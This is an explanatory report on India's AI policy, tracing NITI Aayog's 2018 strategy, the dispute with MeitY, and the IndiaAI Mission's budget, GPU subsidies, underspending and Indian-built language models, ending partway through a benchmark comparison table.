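# India's national AI strategy: from #AIforAll (2018) to the IndiaAI Mission (2024)

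## What did NITI Aayog propose in 2018 and after?

India's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) is based on a discussion paper and a spending programme. NITI Aayog published the paper, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2018 under the slogan #AIforAll. The Cabinet approved the programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years.

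NITI Aayog (National Institution for Transforming India) is the government's policy think tank and seldom runs programmes. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) does run them, and it is responsible for the IndiaAI Mission. Indian budgets are given in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so ₹100 crore is one billion rupees. The most important hardware is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first made for gaming that most AI models now train and run on. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The 2018 paper contains no plan to build one. Its closest proposal is a suggested "moonshot" project on language processing for Indian languages. NITI Aayog mostly pictured AI as something to add to existing work, such as sowing seed or driving a car.

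The paper began with the 2018–19 budget speech, in which the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, gave NITI Aayog the task of developing a national AI programme, according to Entrepreneur. On 8 February 2018, a committee of the government's top civil servants asked NITI Aayog for a strategy, according to SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission*. An earlier task force had just recommended an inter-ministerial mission to coordinate AI work. MeitY, meanwhile, appointed four AI committees of its own, on subjects from data platforms to cybersecurity and law, so two arms of the government were planning much the same thing within months of each other.

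### Five sectors that companies would neglect

NITI Aayog picked healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transportation. It was looking for fields with large externalities, meaning benefits that reach people other than the one who pays. A company investing in such a field bears the whole cost but collects only part of the gain, so it invests less than would be worthwhile for society. Banks and manufacturers, by contrast, had taken up AI early because it raised revenue or cut costs, and a McKinsey survey suggested that the leading sectors also planned the largest increases in spending.

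Agriculture, for example, employed 49% of the workforce and produced 16% of GDP, yet it did not feature in the McKinsey survey. A second McKinsey analysis put it in the bottom third of 19 sectors for AI's potential value. NITI Aayog saw that ranking as a possible reason why private firms had stayed out of the sector, and therefore as grounds for the state to step in.

The inference is plausible, but farming would also rank low if AI had comparatively little to offer it. To rule that out, NITI Aayog would have needed an estimate of the social benefit that investors miss. The one figure it quoted for the gain to farmers, $9 billion of extra income in 2020, covers digital farming in general and came from Accenture, a consultancy that NITI Aayog thanked for its "special contribution" to the paper. The better evidence is a 2017 pilot in which Microsoft and ICRISAT, a crop research institute, sent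 sowing dates and fertiliser advice by text message to more than 3,000 farmers in Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka. The farmers needed only a basic phone. NITI Aayog reported that yields rose by 10% to 30%, but did not explain what it compared them with.

The case for AI is stronger in healthcare, where there is a clear shortage of specialists. India had more than a million new cancer cases a year and barely 2,000 pathologists experienced in cancer. NITI Aayog wanted a national collection of expertly labelled pathology images so that developers could train software to help general pathologists diagnose cancer.

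The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, objected to the choice of sectors within days. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018), in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, called the omission of manufacturing and services an oversight, given how AI might affect jobs and safety there. NITI Aayog's rule of leaving out fields where companies would invest anyway explains that omission, but not the other gaps they found. These included defence, at a time when India was chairing United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and technology for disabled people, which the earlier task force had listed among its ten domains. The externality argument applies to such technology at least as well as it does to smart cities.

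NITI Aayog chose its sectors with India's position in the world in mind, and it acknowledged that the country trailed in research. By one count, India had 386 of the world's 22,000 AI researchers with doctorates, and researchers who spoke to NITI Aayog put the number doing serious work at under 50. Indian AI startups raised $87 million in 2017, while Chinese ones raised over $28 billion. NITI Aayog proposed that India use its "late-movers' advantage" by taking techniques that others had paid to invent and adapting them to its own needs, while building up its own research for the longer run.

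The adapted products could then be used abroad. NITI Aayog called India an "AI garage" for 40% of the world, a workshop for other developing countries with similar problems. For example, a tool for early diagnosis of tuberculosis could be refined in India and then used in South East Asia or Africa. NITI Aayog also described India as an ideal test-bed. Abraham and colleagues objected sharply to this because India had no comprehensive privacy law at the time and no settled rules for AI. They thought the plan risked using Indians as test subjects for technology with unknown effects.

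### Research centres, a shared computer and a market for data

To close the research gap, NITI Aayog proposed two tiers of institutions. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would do basic research, at first inside leading institutes such as the Indian Institute of Science and the top Indian Institutes of Technology. Each CORE would receive perhaps ₹50–100 crore and would mentor weaker institutions around it. Research could include robotics, learning from small data sets and methods for explaining what a model has done. NITI Aayog also proposed national fellowships to keep doctoral students from leaving the country.

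The second tier, the industry-led International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs), would turn research into products for the five sectors. Each would need ₹200–500 crore in combined government and private funding over its first five years. A non-profit company, ICTAI Inc., with a majority of independent private-sector members, would choose and oversee the centres. In return for its money, the corporate partner would get good training data and computing power, and could count the expense towards its corporate social responsibility spending. NITI Aayog wanted ICTAI Inc. to work like DARPA, the American defence research agency, free to pick ambitious projects and close those that failed.

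Both kinds of centre would share a computing platform called AIRAWAT, with a capacity of 100 AI petaflops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and AI petaflops measure less precise arithmetic, which suits machine learning and which chips can do much faster. Japan's ABCI machine, NITI Aayog's model for AIRAWAT, had a rating of 37 petaflops in high-precision arithmetic and 550 when its makers counted low-precision arithmetic. NITI Aayog credited its outline of AIRAWAT to Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs.

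The most detailed of these designs was the National AI Marketplace. NITI Aayog thought that a few large firms held most usable data and bought more through private deals, which left startups with nothing to train on. It proposed three linked markets: one for raw data, one for annotation (the human labelling of images, speech or text) and one for finished models. A diagnostic centre with thousands of scans, for instance, could obtain patients' consent and sell the scans without becoming an AI company. But a copy of a data set is worth as much as the original, so a buyer can resell it and bypass the original seller. To address this, NITI Aayog proposed a decentralised exchange on a blockchain, a shared ledger that would record who had sold what to whom. It wrote that the government was not equipped to build the exchange and should only set the rules, but then suggested that the government might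 build a first version.

That looseness was partly deliberate. In his introduction, NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, wrote that the paper had "consciously avoided" questions of execution and finance, pending wider consultation. Yet the paper gives a cost for each centre, and those figures shaped the later argument over funding.

### Ethics, privacy and liability

NITI Aayog devoted a chapter to the risks of AI. It recommended identifying biases in data and reducing them case by case. For opaque systems, it preferred giving users explanations they could follow over disclosing code. To protect privacy, it backed the data protection law that a committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna was then drafting, along with sector-specific rules and industry self-regulation. It also proposed an ethics council for each research centre.

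The most specific part of NITI Aayog's proposals concerns who pays when an AI system does harm, for example when a hospital's diagnostic software misses a tumour. NITI Aayog wanted to shift attention from blame to causes, as airlines did by investigating every accident and learning from it. It then offered a possible four-part framework.

- **Negligence instead of strict liability.** Under strict liability the developer would owe damages because its product caused the harm, however careful it had been. Under a negligence test the patient must also show that the developer failed to take proper care.
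- **Safe harbours.** A developer that took appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve the product would have limited liability or none.
- **Proportionate damages.** If the developer was 60% at fault and the hospital 40%, each would owe only its share. Should the developer go bankrupt, the patient could not recover the rest from the hospital.
- **Actual harm.** A patient could not sue over a speculative injury or the fear of a future one.

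All four parts favour the firms that build and use AI, and leave more of the loss with the injured person. This can be defended in a young industry whose firms fear ruinous lawsuits. But none of the four parts requires anyone to investigate a failure and publish the cause, and that requirement was what made the comparison with airlines attractive.

Abraham and colleagues argued that safe harbours should wait until India had proper testing standards for critical uses such as healthcare and autonomous vehicles, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a developer had done enough. They wanted mandatory human control wherever a system posed significant risks to safety or rights, and "kill switches" for machines that move. They found no regulatory tools for fairness, such as discrimination impact assessments, and no discussion of the biases in India's historical data. They also objected that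 the smart-cities proposals included elaborate surveillance, online and offline, without firmly requiring that it be lawful. Their complaint that NITI Aayog had ignored the right to an explanation is a little harsh, because NITI Aayog cited the French law that grants one for administrative decisions, though it did not recommend the same for India.

NITI Aayog returned to these questions in a series on "Responsible AI". Part 1, from February 2021, sets out seven principles: safety and reliability; equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability; and the protection and reinforcement of positive human values. NITI Aayog drew them from the Indian Constitution, a firmer basis than the international standards it had borrowed in 2018. Part 2, from August 2021, divides the work of putting the principles into practice among government, companies and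 research institutes. A paper in November 2022 applied them to facial recognition, using Digi Yatra as its test case. Digi Yatra lets passengers pass through airports by face scan. All of this was advice, and the government did not issue its own AI governance guidelines until 2025.

### The dispute over who would run the programme

By 2019 NITI Aayog wanted to implement the strategy it had written. In May it circulated a note to the Cabinet asking for ₹7,500 crore for a cloud platform and new research institutes, Analytics India Magazine reported. MeitY thought it could run a national AI programme for far less, ₹470–480 crore according to Electronics For You. The finance ministry's expenditure committee asked both bodies to explain the difference.

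Much of the gap arose because the two plans differed in scope. NITI Aayog's roadmap had grown to five COREs and 20 ICTAIs. At the 2018 prices, those would cost between ₹4,250 crore and ₹10,500 crore, excluding computers, although private partners were to pay part of it. MeitY had in mind a web portal, a national AI centre and some trial applications in health and education.

MeitY officials complained of overlaps at a meeting in August 2019 and asked the finance ministry to intervene, according to Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY’s Conflict Over AI Mission*. The expenditure committee nevertheless cleared ₹7,000 crore for NITI Aayog's plan through 2024–25, and an official expected NITI Aayog to take charge. But by November the government had set up another committee, under its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, to decide which agency would do what. An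 unnamed senior NITI Aayog official denied any tension, according to *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* (Hunt, 2019). On 11 December 2019 the government told parliament that the details of implementation were still "being finalised" (Ministry of Planning, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

MeitY won responsibility for implementing the national AI mission. Officials quoted in Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning* said the ministry would draft a new proposal with a budget close to NITI Aayog's. A NITI Aayog official explained that the think tank, with few exceptions, did not run programmes. Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY gets go-ahead to implement National AI Mission* reported the same news on 25 January 2021.

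The rivalry between NITI Aayog and MeitY caused some of the delay. Roychoudhury and Alawadhi, in *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal*, blamed a "long-standing tiff" for holding up the national AI centre, and the government would probably not have needed VijayRaghavan's committee if the two bodies had agreed. But after the settlement, when MeitY no longer had to compete with NITI Aayog, more than three years still passed before the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. NITI Aayog went back to writing papers, including an October 2025 report, described by the Press Information Bureau, on how AI could help India's 490 million informal workers.

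### What became of the proposals

The research centres exist in altered form. In September 2018, NITI Aayog, Intel and the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research announced a model ICTAI in Bengaluru, an early attempt at the 2018 design that was to work on healthcare, agriculture and mobility (Anand, 2018, *NITI Aayog partner with Intel, TIFR to set up model AI Centre*). NITI Aayog's planned network of 20 did not follow. Instead, the finance minister's budget speech for 2023–24 led to three Centres of Excellence at leading educational institutions. *Gaining insights into transformative technologies and their social integration* (Koley and Elias, 2025) treats these as the COREs under a new name, with an operational plan from MeitY's expert groups. The centres are to do both basic and applied research, so the two tiers have in effect merged, but the idea of a strong institution supporting weaker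 ones around it survived.

The marketplace proposal faded early. Hunt's account of NITI Aayog's 2019 roadmap includes the centres and AIRAWAT but no marketplace. The nearest successor to the marketplace is AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's platform for data sets and models, which is more like a shared library than a market with prices.

AIRAWAT came closest to the original plan. NITI Aayog published a detailed design for it in January 2020 (date from IndBiz, *NITI Aayog plans cloud platform for next-gen tech*, 2020). In *AIRAWAT*, Singh and Mahindru argued that India's supercomputers were fully booked, built for jobs such as weather modelling, and hard to convert. They wanted one central machine of more than 100 petaflops, publicly funded and hosted by an academic institution, and expected it to be running six months after financial approval.

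MeitY paid for a version twice that size, 200 AI petaflops, which the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government research body, installed in Pune. In May 2023 IndiaAI announced that it ranked 75th among the world's supercomputers. The ranked system combined the new machine with an older one, PARAM Siddhi-AI, which supplied slightly more than half of the combined 410 AI petaflops. TOP500's *Center for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC)* lists the system at 8.5 petaflops on the high-precision test that decides the ranking. By November 2024 it had fallen to 136th, according to an answer given to the Parliament of India.

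The machine was only a proof of concept. In 2023 MeitY planned to expand it to 1,000 AI petaflops, while an April 2025 note from the Press Information Bureau gives a ceiling of 790. By then the main effort had moved to the IndiaAI Mission. Singh and Mahindru had advised against relying on commercial cloud companies because of worries about data sharing and unpredictable costs, but the Mission offers researchers and startups time on GPUs that private providers own.

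## What does the IndiaAI Mission pay for, and how much has been spent?

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1.25 billion, on 7 March 2024. The IndiaAI division of the Digital India Corporation, a company under MeitY, runs it. The announcement on PMINDIA, the prime minister's website, gives the vision as "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". The mission's stated aims are wider access to computing power, better data, Indian-built models, more skilled people, capital for startups, socially useful applications and ethical AI, which together are meant to secure India's "tech sovereignty".

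NITI Aayog left funding questions open in 2018. The IndiaAI Mission gave each component, or pillar, its own budget, which MeitY set out for parliament in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024).

| Pillar | Purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to GPUs | 4,563.36 | 44% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19% |
| Startup Financing | Capital for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 19% |
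| FutureSkills | Fellowships, courses and training labs | 882.94 | 9% |
| Application Development | AI tools for problems that public bodies propose | 689.05 | 7% |
| Datasets Platform | Access to non-personal data | 199.55 | 2% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1% |
| **Total** | | **10,371.92** | |

Computing and foundation models together receive 63% of the money. Safe and Trusted AI receives a fifth as much as the government set aside for overheads.

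Some of the smaller pillars began slowly. In December 2024, nine months after the approval, MeitY was still consulting on how to finance startups. FutureSkills is to support 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a paper from the government's press office, reports that just over 200 had received fellowships by July 2025. The applications pillar has produced more. Its first innovation challenge drew 900 entries, and by August 2026 the mission's hackathons and challenges had led to 62 prototypes and 20 tools in use in public bodies, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

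### How the computing subsidy works

The Cabinet promised at least 10,000 GPUs, "built through public-private partnership". MeitY approves private data-centre companies, caps the hourly price they may charge the mission's users, and pays part of each user's bill. It does not buy the chips itself.

MeitY sets the price by tender. On 16 August 2024 it invited companies to apply, and 19 had bid by the time the tender closed on 28 November. On 30 January 2025 MeitY announced the lowest bid for each type of chip (the L1 price) and gave the other bidders until 14 February to match it. Ten companies had offered 18,693 GPUs but matched the lowest price for only about 14,000, according to Agrawal's *10 Firms Set to Provide 14K GPUs*. Firms such as Yotta Data Services, E2E Networks and Tata Communications already had more than 10,000 of these. Others, including Jio Platforms, still had to buy theirs.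 Approval lasts 36 months, and MeitY can extend it by 12.

Companies can apply to join every quarter, but only at or below the existing prices, according to a 2025 ministry answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. Prices for a given chip should therefore only fall. The government needs no capital of its own because the companies install the hardware, but they must take on that expense without knowing whether anyone will rent it.

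Startups, small businesses, academics, students and government agencies apply for computing time through an online portal. The state pays up to 40% of the price. The average lowest bid was ₹115 per GPU-hour, so a user with the full subsidy would pay ₹69, close to the ₹65 the government now quotes. PIB describes ₹65 as nearly a third of the global average.

Users of the best chips pay more than that average. In July 2025 the subsidised price of an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train large models, was ₹92 an hour, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. At that rate, a startup running eight H100s day and night for 30 days (5,760 GPU-hours) would pay about ₹5.3 lakh.

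Teams building foundation models may get better terms. A person familiar with the scheme told the magazine Outlook Business that the state covers 100% of their computing costs and keeps the 40% rate for other work (Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*). The reported figures for Sarvam AI, the startup with the largest known grant, do not obviously fit this. According to press reports collected by the website veda.ng, Sarvam received a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, which is 40% of its ₹246.71 crore bill for 4,096 H100s over six months. Both accounts can be right only if the state covered the other 60% in some other way. The reports also describe the support as debentures that must convert into shares, which could give the government a stake of 1–2% in the company and would make the support closer to an investment than a grant.

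### From 10,000 GPUs to 38,000

On paper, MeitY passed its target in the first round. By the end of May 2025 the count was above 34,000 GPUs, according to MeitY's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), and in July the minister told parliament it was 34,381, from 14 providers. A third round added 3,850 chips, and in March 2026 the government reported a total of 38,231 (IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026)).

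These chips differ greatly in power, and some are not GPUs. The third round included 700 Nvidia L4s, which are far weaker than an H100, and 1,050 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. Adding the round's 3,850 chips to the earlier 34,381 gives the official "GPU" total of 38,231, so that total apparently includes the TPUs. PIB nevertheless lists the TPUs as additional to the 38,000.

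The official term for these chips is "onboarded", which means that an approved company has offered them through the portal, whether or not they are installed. In June 2025, about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips that the government had approved were installed (Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*). Yotta had by then delivered 1,504 of Sarvam's 4,096 H100s and was testing the rest, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*.

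On 17 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that another 20,000 GPUs would be added "in the coming weeks" (PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026)). They do not seem to have arrived. The total was still 38,231 in March. In July, Vaishnaw assured industry leaders that capacity would grow (Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026)). In October, officials spoke of a bidding round that would bring in 10,000 GPUs, half the number promised, and in November the government's Digital India website still listed "more than 38 thousand".

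Some reports give higher figures. A June headline in the weekly Organiser mentioned 45,000 GPUs (*India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore*, 2026), and an undated trade report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, gave 62,000. Neither figure matches the official statements, and the second may count chips that companies had offered but MeitY had not yet approved.

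Companies offered to supply more chips but objected to the terms. Nine firms passed the technical stage of the fourth tender, and Yotta alone proposed 17,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs. Bidders complained that costs were rising and that contracts were too short to justify large investments (*Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*). They also lacked customers. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

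In response, the government is likely to encourage providers to rent out GPUs to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. In the latest round, it also plans to itself buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to startups and researchers as they apply.

The second change moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the state, and it could be expensive. Running 10,000 GPUs continuously for five years would take 438 million GPU-hours and, at the old average price of ₹115 per GPU-hour, cost about ₹5,040 crore, more than the compute pillar's allocation. The actual cost could be quite different because the officials did not say how many hours a day the state would pay for or at what average price, and users' fees would recover part of it. A five-year purchase made now would also run well past the end of the mission's term in 2029.

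In August 2026 MeitY told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that it had ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops for a government site, the National Informatics Centre's data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, so the system's rating would be 5.5 times that of the 200-petaflop AIRAWAT if both ratings use the same low-precision arithmetic. An H100 delivers roughly one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. On that measure the new system would equal about 1,100 H100s, a small addition to the 12,896 that companies offered in the first tender round alone. There is no sign yet that it has been delivered.

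### Who has received computing time

By July 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours (ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026)). All 38,000 GPUs running day and night would supply that many hours in about ten days. This comparison alone does not show that the chips are almost idle.

The total of 93.18 lakh GPU-hours for all 237 projects cannot show how busy the GPUs are, because it almost certainly leaves out the largest grants. Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs alone would provide about 179 lakh GPU-hours in six months, nearly twice that total. The total is also too small to account for the subsidies under the compute pillar. Takshashila, an Indian policy research institution, put these at more than ₹1,100 crore, with over 85% going to foundation models, but 93.18 lakh GPU-hours at ₹115 each would cost only ₹107 crore, even if the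 state paid the whole price. The official's remark in October is better evidence of weak demand, though it came without numbers.

The total is a better guide to the size of ordinary projects. The average is about 39,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 18 GPUs for three months. A project could use that to adapt an existing model or train a small one, but not to train a large language model from scratch.

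Government bodies have been the main applicants, with 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, according to IANS. Startups and small businesses had 46, early-stage startups 30, and academics and other researchers 27. This is a little surprising because ministers usually present the scheme as help for startups and academia.

### Budgets and actual spending

The outlay is a ceiling on spending over the five years, and parliament votes the money one year at a time. For each year, the budget estimate is the amount allotted before the financial year begins in April, the revised estimate is a correction made during the year, and the actual is what the ministry spent.

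| Financial year | Budget estimate (₹ crore) | Revised estimate (₹ crore) | Spent (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 by December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | not yet issued | not yet known |

The budget estimates come from Menon (2026), in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, and the spending figures from ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026). Menon's chart shows ₹800 crore as actual expenditure for 2025–26, but this is the revised estimate, according to her note. To reach it, MeitY would have had to spend ₹543 crore between January and March 2026, about twice what it spent in the previous nine months. The final figure should appear with the next budget, in February 2027.

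By December 2025, 21 months after the Cabinet's approval, recorded spending totalled ₹276 crore, or 2.7% of the outlay. Even if MeitY spends all of the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore, the total will be about ₹1,819 crore, or 18%, by March 2027, when three of the five years will be over. To use up the rest, MeitY would have to spend nearly ₹4,300 crore in each of the last two years.

A parliamentary committee led by Nishikant Dubey of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party criticised this record in a report tabled on 16 March 2026. MeitY had asked for ₹2,000 crore for the mission in 2026–27 and received half. The committee called it "a matter of concern" that MeitY could not persuade the finance ministry to provide the funds it needed across its programmes. It asked for more realistic budgets and closer coordination between ministries. Members also complained of delays in procuring the promised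 10,000 GPUs. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the 17,300 GPUs reportedly installed by June 2025, unless members meant GPUs bought by the state.

MeitY blamed the slow spending on the time it took to set up institutions, consult interested parties and settle operating guidelines. It said work had "accelerated in recent months" and that the February summit had affected its spending plans. It attributed the smaller allocation to low spending in the first half of 2025–26, according to Das (2026) in *Finance ministry cuts MeitY allocation by 17% for FY27 amid underspending*.

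The explanation is convincing for 2024–25, because bidders had until mid-February 2025 to match the lowest prices, which left about six weeks of the financial year for paying subsidies. It is less convincing for the following year, when more than 34,000 GPUs were on offer by the end of May. The finance ministry's caution also looks reasonable, given that MeitY had spent only 11% of an already reduced budget the year before.

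Part of the problem is the subsidy itself. At an average price of ₹115 per GPU-hour, a 40% subsidy costs the state ₹46. Spending the compute pillar's ₹4,563 crore at that rate would take about three years with all 38,000 GPUs running nonstop. Low bids help users but make the allocation harder to spend. Full subsidies for foundation models and advance purchases of GPU time would spend it faster.

The government also takes time to pay out the grants it approves. Takshashila describes the ₹1,100 crore of subsidies as "disbursed", but that is four times the mission's total spending by December 2025. The figure more likely refers to approved support that the government will pay for as teams use their hours.

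Despite the unspent money, the government has been planning a larger second phase. On 30 January 2026 Vaishnaw said that the first phase would end in five or six months and that "AI Mission 2.0" would follow with significantly more funding (Athrady's *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding* (2026)). In February he said it would focus on research and development, wider use of AI, and small businesses (TelecomLive's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026)). By early December 2026 the government had not announced Cabinet approval for the second phase, and MeitY was still seeking GPUs under the first.

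## What models and datasets has the mission produced?

By late November 2026, teams backed by the IndiaAI Mission had released several language and speech models that they trained in India. The government calls these sovereign models, meaning foundation models built in India under Indian control. Sarvam AI's models are the best documented, and they perform about as well as foreign models of similar size from 2025, but far below the best models of late 2026. The mission has also put thousands of datasets online, but there is little evidence so far of how much people use them.

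### How the government chooses and pays teams

MeitY invited proposals and had received 506 by 30 April 2025, according to enewstime.in. Sachdeva explains in *From Proposals to Products* that applicants sent a short business plan, their credentials, a data strategy and a breakdown of expenses. Expert committees then judged each proposal's technical approach, the team's research record and its fit with India's languages and industries. The winners keep the intellectual property in their models.

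MeitY chose Sarvam first, on 26 April 2025, to build an open model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The Week (2025) reported that Soket AI, Gan AI and Gnani AI followed on 30 May. Eight more teams joined in September, including BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, and two large companies, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra. By July 2026 the government had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones, according to *IndiaAI Mission*.

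Most of the support is computing time. Soket's founder, Abhishek Upperwal, also asked for ₹14.5 crore, partly to collect and clean data, but had no written confirmation that he would get any cash (Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*). The largest award, ₹988.6 crore, went to BharatGen, according to The Tribune. That is ten times Sarvam's reported subsidy and half the mission's budget for foundation models. BharatGen could not have received most of it by December 2025, because the whole mission had spent only ₹276 crore by then.

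In return for GPUs, Sarvam issued the debentures that could give the government a 1–2% stake in the company. In June 2026, officials expected the debentures to convert to shares during Sarvam's $300 million funding round, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Sarvam had raised $234 million of that at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. It is unclear whether the conversion has since happened.

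At that valuation, a 1–2% stake would be worth $15–30 million, but the reported subsidy of ₹98.68 crore is about $12 million. Either the debentures convert at a discount, or they cover more than the reported 40% of Sarvam's computing bill. The second explanation would fit the claim that the state pays the full computing costs of foundation models.

### The main releases

Sarvam's first model after its selection was Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter adaptation of the French model Mistral Small, released in May 2025, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI Launches 24B Parameter Open-Source LLM for Indian Languages*. *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that Sarvam launched two models of its own at the Delhi summit on 18 February 2026. BharatGen and Gnani presented models at the same event, and Chariot followed in November.

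| Model | Parameters | Languages | Trained from scratch | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 32 billion (2.4 billion active) | 22 Indian languages | Yes | Yes |
| Sarvam-105B | 106 billion (10.3 billion active) | 22 Indian languages | Yes | Yes |
| BharatGen Param2 | 17 billion (2.4 billion active) | 22 Indian languages | Probably | Unclear |
| Gnani Vachana (voice) | Unclear | Indian languages | Unclear | Unclear |
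| Chariot-1 | 10.7 billion (4 billion active), plus two smaller versions | English and 10 Indian languages | Yes | Unclear |

If a model has open weights, anyone can download its parameters and run it. All the language models in the table use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). This reduces the computation needed to run a large model.

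Sarvam trained its 105B model on 12 trillion tokens and its 30B model on 16 trillion, entirely in India and on the mission's GPUs, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. The company devoted a substantial part of the training to the ten most spoken Indian languages. Both models are free to download, but early users found gaps in the software for deploying them (Open Source For You, *Sarvam AI Launches Open Source Models But Developer Adoption Faces Friction*, 2026).

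The evidence on Param2 is weaker. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) provisionally class it as fully Indian, but they had not verified that BharatGen trained it from scratch. BharatGen's grant is meant to pay for models of up to a trillion parameters, about 60 times Param2's size.

Chariot-1 includes a language model and a text-to-speech model. MeitY counts its developer, Chariot, among the first four teams selected, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Those four were Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan. Chariot was founded only in 2026, so it is probably Gan's successor. The model sizes come from Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026), although Sarvam's models predate the ones its title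 describes as India's first.

Chariot-1 includes IndicShift, an open-source alphabet shared by 12 Indian scripts. The sound "ka", for instance, has one character in the Hindi script and another in the Bengali script, so a model normally has to learn the two separately. IndicShift reduces 1,012 characters to 350 letters. Chariot's researchers found that Indian text then needed as little as 40% of the tokens that OpenAI's GPT system uses, which makes each answer cheaper. They also found that their models scored 5–8% better on Indian languages with the same amount of computing.

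In November, two other mission-backed teams, Soket and ZenteiQ, released models that run offline for secure work in coding, mathematics and science, according to Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026).

### Do they beat foreign models in Indian languages?

Sarvam evaluated its Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B models with a test it built itself. It translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages and wrote each translation in both the native script and the Roman letters that many Indians use for messaging, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam reports that Sarvam-105B won 90% of the comparisons on average and Sarvam-30B won 89%.

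To the test's credit, Sarvam published the prompts, used another company's model, Gemini, as judge and included the informal spelling that most tests leave out. But Sarvam also chose which models to compare with its own. Prompts translated from English reveal little about a model's knowledge of Indian life, and Gemini may be a poor judge of fluency in languages such as Santali, which have little written text online.

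Chariot tested its real-time speech transcription model against rivals, including Google's and ElevenLabs', and announced in October 2026 that its own was the most accurate in the ten most spoken Indian languages (Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google* (2026)).

Independent evidence is scarce. Agarwal and Jain found that Indian developers report results on different Indian-language tests, so it is hard to compare even Indian models with one another. They also scored each field of AI for the maturity of its testing, and gave Indian languages 2 out of 6, with zero for both shared benchmarks and independent checks. IndicParam, a benchmark for 11 less common languages, evaluates Sarvam-30B and Param2, but some of its creators are affiliated with BharatGen. The claims are plausible, especially for languages that foreign developers neglect, but nobody has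 shown that they hold against the best current models.

### How far behind are they on general tasks?

Agarwal is a deputy director general at the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the national identity system, and Jain was an intern there. They collected published scores in eight fields, from coding to scientific research, and ran no tests of their own. They compared Indian models with four leading foreign ones and with three that use 12–50 billion active parameters. The table gives each group's best score on benchmarks that Sarvam also reports.

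| Benchmark | Leading model | Mid-sized foreign model | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 87.2 (Inkling) | 78.7 |
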